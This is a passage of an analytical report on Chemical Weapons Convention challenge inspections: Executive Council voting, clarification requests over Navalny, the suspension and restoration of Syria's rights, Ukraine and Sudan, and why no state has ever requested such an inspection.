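Other governments learn less than the inspectors did, because the report summarises the team's work "in a general way" and the detailed information goes into an appendix that stays with the Secretariat. This protects the inspected state's secrets but makes the findings harder for a sceptical government to check. The Director-General sends the final report to all member states, then gives the Council the assessments of the requesting and inspected states and any views from other members.

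### The Council's three questions

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the Council to review the final report as soon as it receives it. The Council must address any concerns about three questions:

- whether a breach has occurred;
- whether the request was within the scope of the Convention;
- whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection.

The last two questions concern the requesting state's conduct. They resemble the grounds on which the Council could have stopped the inspection, but the Council now has the inspectors' findings and no 12-hour deadline.

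The requesting and inspected states may both take part in the review. Article IX bars them from the earlier vote on stopping the inspection but contains no such bar for the review. The natural reading is that either state can vote if it has a seat on the Council, even though this lets an accused member judge its own case.

If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection. The Convention sets no amount and does not require the Council to charge anything. It is unclear whether the phrase covers only the OPCW's costs or also losses such as a factory's lost production. Under Article VIII, the Council can also ask a state to correct an abuse of rights, so a government that kept making abusive requests could in principle face the same sanctions as other violators. Neither rule should pose much risk to a government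 that made an honest mistake.

### The 28-vote majority

Because a decision of substance requires 28 votes, 14 members can prevent a finding by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. An accused state that sits on the Council and votes against the finding needs only 13 others to block it.

The voting rules favour the accuser before the inspection and the accused state afterwards. Suppose 20 members side with the accuser, eight with the accused state and 13 with neither. The inspection goes ahead, because stopping it would take 31 votes. But if the members split the same way over the result, the Council cannot find a breach.

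A failed proposal to find a breach does not clear the accused state. The Council would also need 28 votes to declare that no breach had occurred or that the accuser had abused its rights. A divided Council would most likely reach no judgment.

### Unclear facts and refused entry

If the report leaves the facts unclear, the requesting state can ask the Council to obtain clarification from the inspected state. If the requesting state finds the answers inadequate, the Council may have a group of experts examine the available information. If the matter is still unresolved after 60 days, or sooner if the requesting state considers it urgent, that state can seek a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, which requires the support of a third of the members (65 of 193). It could also request another inspection, though it would risk a finding of abuse.

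The Council or the Conference can, with authorisation from the UN General Assembly, ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on a disputed point of law. An opinion might settle whether the Council has the power to find a breach, but it would not establish what was in a laboratory that inspectors could not enter.

Refusing to admit the inspectors is legally simpler, because it is a breach whatever the site contains. The Council can act without waiting for a final report, because it must keep the case under consideration throughout the procedure. It can ask the state to admit the inspectors by a certain date, though this too takes 28 votes.

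A dispute over entry could last for months, which would give a guilty state far more than the usual five days to remove evidence. A government hiding a large production line might therefore refuse entry, committing an obvious breach to avoid exposing a worse one.

### Sanctions and referral to the United Nations

Article XII provides for three kinds of measures, each with its own condition.

| Condition | What the Conference can do |
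| --- | --- |
| A state fails to meet the Council's request to correct a problem by the deadline | Restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges, on the Council's recommendation |
| Prohibited activities could seriously damage the object and purpose of the Convention | Recommend collective measures to the member states |
| The case is particularly grave | Bring it to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council |

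A suspension lasts until the state "undertakes the necessary action" to meet its obligations. The Conference cannot expel a member, because Article VIII forbids depriving any state of its membership. This is sensible, since an expelled state would no longer have any obligations to the inspectors. The Conference can only recommend collective measures, so each government decides whether to carry them out.

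The Council can also bypass the Conference and take a grave and urgent case to the United Nations. But Trapp warns that a referral may lead to no action, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto it. Russia vetoed several attempts to renew a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syrian government forces for chemical attacks.

### How governments have voted

For its first 15 years the Council took nearly all its decisions by consensus, and it delayed or avoided those on which members disagreed. Trapp cites observers who called this a "culture of deferral". The approach worked better than that phrase suggests when Russia and the United States were about to miss the final deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons. Governments briefly considered using Article XII but decided it would be unwise. After more than a year of negotiation,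 they agreed on regular reports and reviews, in a decision that used the word "compliance" only twice.

That approach suited two states that admitted they were late. It failed with Syria, which denied using chemical weapons. In November 2017 the Council considered two rival drafts. One, from Iran and Russia, questioned the investigators' findings about an attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, while the other, from the United States and three other countries, held the Syrian government responsible. The Council could not agree on a response.

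In April 2018 Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain into the nerve agent attack in March on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The Council did not adopt the proposal. The vote was about who should investigate, so the Council did not find against Russia or endorse the British case.

Two months later, supporters of a stronger OPCW role took the question of responsibility for chemical attacks to a special session of the Conference. A proposal there needs two thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions do not count against it. The table gives the main votes that followed and the number of votes needed, calculated from those cast for and against.

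| Conference vote | For | Against | Needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2018: have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 | 71 |
| November 2018: Chinese and Russian draft on the OPCW's "integrity" | 30 | 82 | 75 |
| November 2018: 2019 budget, including money for the new investigators | 99 | 27 | 84 |
| April 2021: suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 68 |

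The 2021 suspension began with a Council decision on 9 July 2020. Investigators had concluded that there were reasonable grounds to blame the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and the Council gave Syria 90 days to meet three demands. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, Syria had to declare the facilities, materials and munitions connected with the attacks, disclose all its remaining chemical weapons and correct its original declaration. It did none of these in time.

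In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it remained bound by all its obligations. According to AP (2026), no member state had received such a sanction before.

The figures for that vote, which Asharq Al-Awsat took from an AFP report, also include 34 abstentions. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, the motion would have needed 91 votes and failed by four. If the Council's 41 members had split in the same proportions, about 26 would have voted in favour, two short of the number needed for a decision. But at least 28 members voted for the Council's demands in 2020, so the Council can act against a violator when the evidence is strong and enough members are willing.

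There is little sign that losing these rights changed the Assad government's behaviour. The OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a Council decision adopted after Assad's fall, refers to more than 11 years of obstruction by his government. The suspension was in force for more than three of those years. Cooperation began only when a new government took over.

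The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, exactly six years after it had set the 90-day deadline. DW reports that the Council cited a "significant change in circumstances". Qatar submitted the draft, and 66 other states co-sponsored it, according to the Qatari Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). DW's count of 67 co-sponsors includes Qatar.

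Syria had not yet met the condition set in 2021, which required the Director-General to confirm that the country had completed every measure demanded in 2020. Abdulghany notes that 19 of the 26 issues raised by the Secretariat were still open on 29 June 2026. In November 2025 the Conference had made an exception, for Syria only, that allowed the Council to restore the country's rights on the basis of progress.

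Relaxing the condition may lead the next state under sanctions to expect the same treatment. But the new government had opened sites and records and amended the declaration, and continuing to punish it for its predecessor's conduct would have given it less reason to cooperate. The decision also fits the wording of Article XII, which ties a suspension to whether the state undertakes the necessary action and arguably does not require the state to have finished that action.

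Russia has lost influence on the Council without any formal sanction. Interfax-Ukraine reports that Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat, receiving 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. The OPCW recorded Russia as an observer at the Council's session in March 2026. If another state requested an inspection in Russia while it had no seat, Russia could take part in the Council's review but could not vote, and would need 14 other members to withhold support instead of 13.

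## What states have used instead of challenge inspections

Governments that suspected a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention have sent written questions, invited OPCW experts to their own territory, voted to set up special teams or investigated on their own. Almost none of these methods lets outsiders enter the accused state's territory unless that state agrees after the accusation. A challenge inspection needs no new agreement because every member consented to such inspections when it joined.

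### Clarification requests

A clarification request obliges the accused state to answer questions but not to let anyone in. Under paragraph 2 of Article IX, any member can send its questions directly to another. The recipient must reply within 10 days with "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised", a standard that Russia (2021) quoted to Britain in a diplomatic note. The reply must also explain how the information resolves the matter.

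A state that wants to apply more pressure can go through the Executive Council under paragraph 4. The Council has 24 hours to forward the request, and the accused state again has 10 days to answer. If the requesting state finds the answer inadequate, it can take the same steps as after an unclear inspection report: further questions, a group of experts and, under paragraph 7, a special session of the Conference. It can also demand a special session of the Council, which may recommend measures.

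The other paragraphs support this procedure. A member can ask the Council for relevant information the Council holds (paragraph 3), and a state under suspicion can ask the Council to clarify that state's own situation (paragraph 5). The Council must tell all members about any clarification request (paragraph 6).

None of these steps lets anyone inspect a site. The experts work from information that is already available or that governments choose to supply, so a false but consistent answer could go undetected throughout the procedure. The requesting state also decides for itself whether it is satisfied, so an honest answer may not resolve its concern.

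### Questions about Navalny in 2020 and 2021

In August 2020 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight over Siberia. Doctors treated him in Omsk and then in Berlin. The German government blamed a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which Soviet chemists had developed.

Russia used paragraph 2 before its accusers did. On 23 September it gave Germany ten days to hand over test results, biological material and other clinical samples, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. In October, Germany's ambassador told the Council that Russia had to explain how someone came to use a nerve agent against a Russian citizen on Russian soil, Arab News reported.

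In a larger exchange a year later, 45 states led by Britain sent Russia a joint request on 5 October 2021 and gave it 10 days to answer (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). They asked what Russia had done to investigate Navalny's poisoning and what it still planned to do. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry (2021), they also asked why Russia had not accepted the Technical Secretariat's standard procedures for a visit by OPCW experts.

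Two days later Russia sent its own questions to Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The Trench's account of that year's Conference, *OPCW*, reports that neither side was satisfied with the answers it received. At the Conference, 55 members made a joint statement about the case. In 2022 the European Union (2022) was still calling on Russia to give substantive replies.

Both sides got replies, but paragraph 2 doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a reply is sufficient. Russia could point out that the test results were in Western laboratories, and the 45 states that the crime scene was in Russia, but neither side could make the other share what it had.

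### The request of 5 March 2026

Navalny survived, returned to Russia and died in a prison colony on 16 February 2024. Almost two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia "categorically rejected" the allegation, according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026).

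Epibatidine is not on any of the Convention's schedules, but the Director-General told the five governments on 2 March that killing someone with it would still count as using a chemical weapon, whether the toxin came from an animal or a laboratory. He repeated this in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

On 5 March the five governments sent a request under paragraph 4, and the Council's chairperson forwarded it to Russia the same day, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026). The questions appear in France's *Navalny article IX* (2026), a speech to the Council. The five governments asked Russia to explain:

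- how Navalny came to receive epibatidine while he was in a state penal colony;
- what Russia had done to identify whoever acquired, handled and administered it;
- how long Russia had run a chemical weapons programme based on epibatidine;
- why it had not declared that programme.

Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the request a deliberate provocation and an abuse of the Convention. In *Statement by the Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the OPCW* (2026), he argued that the five were demanding that Russia admit to a murder and a secret weapons programme, not seeking clarification. He complained that they had not supplied the test results or explained who took the samples, where, or how the samples reached Western laboratories. He also suggested that someone in the West could have added synthetic epibatidine to the samples.

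Tarabrin had a point that the questions about a weapons programme assume one exists. Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski, Deputy Permanent Representative of Germany*, inferred the programme from the poisoning. That is a weak inference, because chemists have been able to make epibatidine since the 1990s, when researchers studied it as a painkiller. Killing one man with it would not require a production line, though it would still breach the Convention.

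His complaint about the samples is also reasonable, because other governments cannot assess a laboratory result without knowing where the sample came from. But Russia should still have said what it had done to investigate. Navalny died in Russian custody, so Russia controls the prison records and can question the staff. An innocent government could have described its inquiries without accepting the rest of the accusation.

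Russia formally responded on 13 March, eight days after the request, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026). The Council decided to "remain seized of the matter", which keeps the case open without judging Russia's response. On 4 May, France wrote to the Council again about the request and the response, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). France may have written that day, the sixtieth after the request, because paragraph 7 lets a state seek a special session of the Conference if its concern remains unresolved after 60 days.

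During the Council's July session, Tarabrin denied that Russia was unwilling to cooperate and said it had given all its explanations on time, according to RIA Novosti's *Permanent Representative to the OPCW Refutes Claims That Russia Is Unwilling to Cooperate* (2026). In October Britain told the Council that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine to poison Navalny. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* does not mention the clarification request or call for a special session, but it supports a new network of laboratories for analysing biological toxins. The Council backed a decision to strengthen the OPCW's capacity for such work. This could help the OPCW check a future claim like the one about Navalny, if it can get samples.

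### Technical assistance visits

A technical assistance visit under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e) starts with an invitation from the state that wants help. The host decides what the experts see and can decide whether the OPCW publishes their report. The accused state has no part in the visit and does not have to show anything, unless it is the host.

Britain invited the OPCW after the Salisbury attack in 2018, and Germany did so after Navalny's collapse in 2020. In both cases the OPCW confirmed that a Novichok-type agent was present, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Russia. These results gave other governments independent evidence about the chemical, but the experts had no mandate to say who had used it.

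The accused state can attack the host's control over the report. Russia's ambassador at the time, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the Secretariat had concealed Germany's request from Russia. He also said that the Council received only a short summary of the report, with the important passages blacked out at Germany's request, according to TASS. A state has good reasons to protect a patient's medical data or the formula of a nerve agent, but governments that see only a summary cannot check the work behind it.

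An accused state can also invite the experts itself. On 1 October 2020 Russia requested a visit, which would have taken the experts to the territory where the poisoning took place. Russia (2021) told the Council that it had wanted them to join in analysing the samples taken from Navalny in Omsk and to compare the results with the OPCW's own. The two sides could not agree on the terms, and each blamed the other. During a challenge inspection, the inspectors and the inspected state also argue about access, but the state cannot end the inspection by rejecting the terms.

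### Ukraine

By March 2026, OPCW experts had made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine, which accuses Russian troops of using chemicals on the battlefield. The OPCW (2025) describes the first, which concerned an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka. The Ukrainians gave the team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The team interviewed witnesses, checked the date and location data of photographs and other files, and confirmed that the samples had an unbroken record of custody. Two laboratories then independently found CS, a tear gas.

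The three visits confirmed CS in several battlefield samples, which is strong evidence that the gas was present where the Convention bans its use as a method of warfare. The samples do not by themselves show who fired the grenades or how often, and Ukrainian forces, not the OPCW, collected the ones from Illinka. Korczynski told the Council that Ukraine had registered more than 12,500 cases, but that count comes from one side in the war, and the visits covered only a few of those cases.

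In July 2025 Ukraine asked the OPCW to set up an independent mechanism that could collect more evidence and identify the perpetrators. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reported that the request might need the support of a majority of member states. In March 2026 the Director-General confirmed that the Secretariat could not set up such a mechanism on its own, because its mandate to identify perpetrators covers only Syria. The Secretariat may, however, lend its expertise to a state that investigates an attack on its own territory.

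Ukraine therefore investigated the attacks itself and published a national report in November 2026. Ukraine concluded that Russia was using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces, according to the British statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero. Britain added that the Secretariat had confirmed that the report's methods met the Secretariat's standards. That makes the report more credible than a bare accusation, but it does not confirm the report's conclusion, and Britain went on to call for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

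Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of doing so. *Russia Awaits the OPCW's Reaction to Ukraine's Violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Aleshin, 2026) reports that Russia told the Council that Ukrainian forces had fired munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, in the Donetsk region on 6 January and 17 April 2026. Western governments accuse Russian troops of using the same chemical.

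Russia requested its own technical assistance visit on 7 July 2025, a day before Ukraine asked for an investigation mechanism. The Secretariat was still discussing legal and technical aspects of the request with Russia that November. A year later, Russia was hoping for a visit in 2027, according to *Moscow Counts on a Visit by OPCW Experts in 2027* (Fenin, 2026). The location may be one difficulty, because if Russia wants the experts to visit the occupied part of Donetsk, they would be accepting a Russian invitation to land that most countries regard as Ukrainian.

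The delay also shows that a technical assistance visit can do little about an urgent accusation when the host and the Secretariat disagree about terms. A challenge inspection must begin within days, even if the inspected state uses all the time it is allowed.

### The special teams for Syria

The OPCW's most extensive investigative work outside routine inspections has been in Syria. Non-routine missions took up 820 of the OPCW's 3,530 inspector days in 2024, or 23%. One team examined whether Syria had declared all its chemical weapons, another whether someone had used a chemical weapon in a particular incident, and a third who was responsible.

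The Declaration Assessment Team began examining Syria's declaration in 2014. It raised gaps and contradictions with Syrian officials, who amended the declaration 20 times in response. The amendments added a weapons factory, four research and development sites, and work on six chemical agents. This achieved more than the written questions to Russia, probably because the experts could keep returning to the same officials with new discrepancies. But the experts depended on those officials for answers, and most of the issues they had raised were still open when the Assad government fell.

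The Fact-Finding Mission examines whether someone used toxic chemicals as weapons, but it has no mandate to say who did. When it cannot get to a site in time, it can work from interviews, documents and samples, but these do not always provide enough evidence. In two reports published in 2024, it found too little information to conclude that chemical weapons had been used in three incidents in 2017.

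The Investigation and Identification Team, which the Conference created in 2018, can name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Syria refused to let the team visit relevant places or deal with Syrian officials, and continued to refuse throughout 2024. The team still reached conclusions from outside evidence. In February 2024, for example, it found reasonable grounds to blame Islamic State for a 2015 mustard gas attack on the town of Marea.

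Syria's new authorities gave the team access to Syrian territory and to original documents about an attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. In January 2026, the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder there, injuring 35 people. The team cannot punish anyone, so it sends its findings to the Council and the UN Secretary-General.

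One arrangement in Syria came much closer to a challenge inspection. In 2016 the Council told the Secretariat to inspect two sites of the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, a Syrian government institute, twice a year. The Secretariat chose the dates and did not need an invitation from Syria each time. Its inspectors were to have "full and unfettered access" to every building and room. In principle, they had stronger rights inside the buildings than challenge inspectors, who have to negotiate managed access, but only at these two sites.

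Even this access left questions open. Inspectors had completed 11 rounds by November 2024, compared with the 16 they would have completed at two a year from 2017. In 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of the sites, and six years later Syria had still not given them enough information to close the issue. Inspectors with full access may find a suspicious chemical, but they still need an explanation of where it came from and what it was for.

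Problems also remained after the new government gave its consent. In August 2025, experts from Assad's weapons programme reported undeclared items that included 75 cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. By the time the OPCW's team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The Secretariat had advised the authorities to leave the items in place. The government promised to investigate, and nothing the OPCW published in March established that anyone had meant to hide evidence. But the visit came five months after the experts' report, which left far more time for evidence to be lost than the five days that a challenge inspection allows.

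### Bilateral talks and national investigations

Two states can settle a suspicion between themselves only if both are willing, and paragraph 2 preserves their right to arrange inspections by mutual consent. Tarabrin told the Council that the Russian embassy in London sent more than 60 notes asking for explanations after the Salisbury attack, and that Britain ignored the vast majority of them. Britain had already concluded that Russia was responsible, so it had little reason to treat Moscow as a partner in the investigation.

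A state can also investigate alone. Britain held a public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, who handled a perfume bottle containing Novichok in Amesbury, near Salisbury, four months after the attack on the Skripals. Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reports that the inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible. The inquiry could call witnesses and examine evidence in Britain, but it had no power to question officials or enter laboratories in Russia.

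In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in the country's civil war, and Sudan is conducting its own investigation. Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked for clarification through the Executive Council under Article IX, paragraph 4, and Sudan answered. The Council noted the answers in July 2025 and decided in October to keep the matter open.

In March 2026 Britain demanded that Sudan release its findings without further delay, and in November it was still calling on Sudan to complete the investigation and share the results. Sudan's investigators have better access to Sudanese military bases than any foreigner is likely to get, but they work for the government that is under suspicion. A report that cleared the army would persuade few of its accusers unless outsiders could check the evidence.

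The OPCW Director-General told the Council in March that the Secretariat had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work on Sudan and had no authority to act on its own initiative. Any member state could have enabled it to act by requesting a challenge inspection.

### Access without fresh consent

The table compares these methods with a challenge inspection. "Fresh consent" means the accused state's agreement to a particular visit after the accusation.

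| Method | Who starts it | Access it gives | What the accused state must show | Reaches its territory without fresh consent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarification request | Any member state | None | Enough information to answer the concern, within 10 days | No |
| Technical assistance visit | The state that wants help | Whatever the host offers | Nothing | No |
| Declaration Assessment Team | The OPCW, for Syria | Consultations and agreed visits | That its declaration is accurate and complete | No |
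| Fact-Finding Mission | The OPCW, for Syria | Interviews, samples and agreed visits | Nothing specific | No |
| Investigation and Identification Team | The Conference, for Syria | Outside evidence and, since Assad's fall, access in Syria | Nothing specific | No, in practice |
| Inspections of the Syrian research centre | The Council | Every room at two sites | An explanation of suspicious findings | Yes, but only at those sites |
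| Bilateral talks | Either state | Whatever both agree | Whatever both agree | No |
| National investigation | The state that investigates | Its own territory | Nothing to outsiders, unless it chooses to publish | No |
| Challenge inspection | Any member state | Any site, under managed access | Every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance | Yes |

The lack of access matters less after an attack in another country, because much of the evidence is where the victims are. Experts could examine soil from a Ukrainian trench and samples from Salisbury without entering Russia. They could identify the chemical, even if they could not trace it to its makers.

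Secret production is much harder to examine from outside. Samples from Navalny's body might prove that he had epibatidine in his blood, but not that a Russian laboratory was making it as a weapon. A challenge inspection could get inspectors into such a laboratory, but the requesting state would have to name the site, and the five governments did not name one in their questions to Russia.

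## Why no challenge inspection has ever been requested

According to the OPCW, no member state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, the date of the latest official count and 28 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force. The main disputes since then, over Navalny's death, Sudan and Ukraine, were still ongoing in the autumn of 2026, and the accusers were pursuing them through other channels.

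Some people had expected states to request challenge inspections regularly. Mathews recalls in the Thakur and Haru volume that in 1992 there was talk of at least three or four requests a year. At that rate, states would have made between 84 and 112 requests by the middle of 2025.

The Director-General says no state has requested a challenge inspection because the drafters designed these inspections for "a different security and political environment". Member states now worry mostly about the use of toxic chemicals, and they have asked for ad hoc missions instead. The note lists Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom as places where the Secretariat has worked in this way over the past decade.

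The shift from hidden stocks to actual use partly explains why no state has requested a challenge inspection. A government whose citizens have been poisoned at home wants experts to test the samples, and it can invite them without accusing anyone. But the shift does not explain why states have also never requested an investigation of alleged use, the procedure designed for such cases. Nor does it explain the lack of requests in the Convention's first years, when the main public accusation concerned a hidden stockpile and most of the ad hoc missions did not yet exist.

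### American suspicions of Iran

Around 2000, U.S. intelligence officials told Congress that Iran still had several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, including nerve and blister agents, and was seeking foreign help to make more. Iran, a party to the Convention, denied breaking it. Tucker (2001) argued in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?* that the United States should request a challenge inspection of a suspected violator within a year, or help a close ally to do so.

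To follow this advice, he said, American intelligence agencies would have to build a case they were willing to share with the OPCW, and the government would have to prepare to host an inspection that the accused state requested in retaliation. He also wanted President George W. Bush to promise not to use his power under American law to refuse an inspection, since Iran could otherwise claim the same right. The United States was poorly placed to criticize other states at the time because it had not declared its chemical industry to the OPCW until May 2000, three years late.

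In January 2002 John Bolton, the State Department's senior official for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections might "in some cases be the most appropriate mechanism" for resolving doubts. He rejected the view that requesting one was an abuse of power, but no request followed. At the 2003 review conference the United States repeated its accusation against Iran in more detail, saying the country had stockpiled blister, blood and choking agents and had made some nerve agents. It also expressed concern about Sudan.

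China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia objected, arguing that a state must exhaust every form of consultation before requesting an inspection. The text of Article IX does not support that reading, which applied to all states but would have given Iran months of warning. Tucker found Washington's reasons for not requesting an inspection unclear, but guessed that it did not want to reveal its intelligence or feared a retaliatory request.

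### Cuba and Guantánamo Bay

Tucker's 2002 workshop report mentions that Cuba had accused the United States of violating the Convention at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay. Cuba did not request a challenge inspection. Asada discusses an inspection of the base only as a legal hypothetical, and he thinks Cuba would gladly have helped the inspectors.

Cuba's reasons for holding back are a matter of conjecture. It was one of the six governments that wanted consultations first, so a sudden request would have undercut its argument. A request also risked an American one in return. And an inspection that found nothing would have cleared the base, ending an accusation that could stand as long as nobody checked it.

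### Syria after Douma

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town, killing about 43 people and injuring more than 500, according to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Pentagon called the strikes a justified, legitimate and proportionate response.

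Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why the United States had not asked the OPCW to inspect these sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argued that the allies should have requested an inspection instead of attacking, and that they could still do so. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons specialist, told him that they probably would not, because the war was winding down and governments wanted to return to business as usual.

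The answer to Walker's question differs from site to site. About 76 of the missiles hit the research centre at Barzah, near Damascus, where the OPCW already had the right to inspect twice a year. Its inspectors had visited in November 2017, found no scheduled chemicals in their samples and seen nothing that conflicted with the Convention.

Greengarden replies that these visits were weak. Syria had postponed the first one, which gave it more than five weeks' notice, and the inspectors did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have shortened the notice to days but given inspectors weaker rights inside the buildings. It would have been more useful at the other two sites, which were in a storage complex outside Homs that the standing arrangement did not cover.

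Unlike missile strikes, an inspection required cooperation, and Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to negotiate or to open the sites. Refusal would have been a clear breach of the Convention, but it would also have damaged the procedure the first time it was used.

### Russia

The governments that accuse Russia have so far asked it questions and helped Ukraine collect evidence. In March 2026 Rampling told the Council that Britain supported "without reservation" the Secretariat's technical help for Ukraine's own investigation.

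Challenge inspections are meant to find undeclared programmes like the epibatidine programme that five governments allege Russia has. But those governments have not named a site, and a laboratory that made enough epibatidine to kill one man might fit in a single room.

An inspection would do even less to settle the battlefield accusations. Russia may lawfully keep tear gas for its police, so finding it in a warehouse would not show that soldiers had fired it in Ukraine. Inspectors would have to find military munitions filled with it, or orders to use it.

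### Which explanations hold up

The risk of exposing intelligence sources is real but limited. A requesting state does not have to reveal its sources, but Tucker's workshop expected anything given to the Council to leak. The participants therefore advised using press reports and other public material as far as possible. The requesting state's observer can give more sensitive details in confidence to the inspectors, who can leave them out of their report. Even so, inspectors who go straight to one door in a large complex show the host that someone has disclosed information about the site.

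The fear of revealing intelligence could have mattered a great deal in Iran, where the accusation rested on secret intelligence. It is a weak explanation for Syria, because firing a missile at a building reveals an interest in it, as an inspection request would. Greengarden adds that thousands of videos from Syria were publicly available, although these mostly showed the effects of attacks and could not be used to locate the chemicals.

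Fear that an inspection would find no evidence of a violation fits more of the cases. Asada argues that if the public took such a result as proof of innocence, it would be harder for the United States to justify acting alone against a state it still suspected. He sees the same thinking in American opposition to letting the OPCW's political bodies rule on violations.

The fear is reasonable because an inspection is unlikely to find clear evidence of a violation. Asada thinks chemical programmes are much harder to verify than nuclear ones, and that an inspection might reveal nothing if the accuser does not know the exact site. The workshop's experts expected a violator to refuse entry rather than be caught with shells filled with chemical agent.

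Greengarden answers that the accusing state can request another inspection. He is right about the law, but each inspection that finds no violation makes the next request look more like harassment.

Whether the evidence would survive depends on what the accused state is hiding. If Iran really had thousands of tonnes of agent, and American officials knew where, Iran could not have removed it all in five days. But the officials may have known the quantity better than the location. Chlorine is easier to move, and because it has many civilian uses, finding a cylinder proves little by itself. Greengarden notes that chlorine gas leaves lasting chemical traces in wood, concrete and soil. Those traces would help most where someone had released the gas, and OPCW investigators were already examining such places in Syria.

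Washington worried about retaliation from Iran, which had answered American accusations with its own. An Iranian request would have forced the President either to admit inspectors or to use a power of refusal that breaches the Convention. Greengarden expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous, but that seems too optimistic. Blocking takes 31 of the 41 votes, so America's friends would find a Syrian request as hard to block as Syria's friends would find a Western one. Britain's practice inspections suggest it would be better to prepare sensitive sites well enough that a hostile request does little harm.

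Diplomatic harm from a formal accusation, in the sense of offending the accused state, is the explanation that the cases support least. Workshop participants warned that many governments would see a request made without private talks as a "slap in the face". Yet the governments in these cases were willing to give offence. The United States publicly accused Iran of hoarding nerve agent and bombed Syria. The five governments accused Russia of poisoning a prisoner, and Russia called even their written questions a provocation.

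Requesting an inspection is riskier for a state than making an accusation in a speech, because inspectors then check the claim. The accuser also needs support from governments that dislike the procedure, including some that may sit on the Council when it reviews the result.

Consultation and clarification have probably made some challenge inspections unnecessary. Mathews reports that a number of states have used the clarification procedure to resolve concerns about compliance, and concerns that two governments settle privately never become public cases. The workshop recommended private talks for minor matters and a challenge inspection for serious ones, such as the production of chemical weapons. By that standard, the American charge against Iran warranted a challenge inspection.

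The cases suggest that accusers don't request inspections mainly because they have more to lose from an inspection than from an open accusation. They often lack a precise location, they doubt that inspectors would find anything conclusive, and a clean result would weaken a charge they could otherwise keep repeating. The other reasons matter in some disputes and hardly at all in others.

### Does the power deter, or has disuse emptied it?

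Challenge inspections can deter violations even if nobody requests one. Governments may have avoided building secret weapons plants because any other member could have sent inspectors to them. India and South Korea offer some support for this. Tucker reports that both declared stockpiles to the OPCW after years of denying that they had any. They may have had other motives, but the treaty exposed every hidden depot to inspection.

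On the other reading, would-be violators have noticed that no state ever requests an inspection. Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged it would become and the more proof a requesting state would have to provide. According to the 2002 workshop report, some officials and analysts feared that the provisions would "lose all political credibility" and stop deterring violations unless they were used soon. The participants agreed that a first request was long overdue and thought that challenge inspections could no longer be described as a normal part of the system.

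Asada argued in 2006 that openly accusing other states of violations without requesting a challenge inspection would damage the procedure's credibility. In *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban* (2007), Tucker listed challenge inspections among four safeguards that member states had failed to use effectively. He quoted the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had said in 2003 that the inspection system could not detect the misuse of chemicals outside the treaty's schedules, except perhaps through a challenge inspection. If they were right, not using challenge inspections leaves the treaty weakest against new toxic chemicals that the schedules don't list.

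Busch and Pilat, in a book that NDU Press (2018) reviewed, blamed the OPCW for not pressing harder with challenge inspections. The reviewer objected that Busch and Pilat might be asking for more than the member states wanted. The objection is fair, because only a member state can request a challenge inspection.

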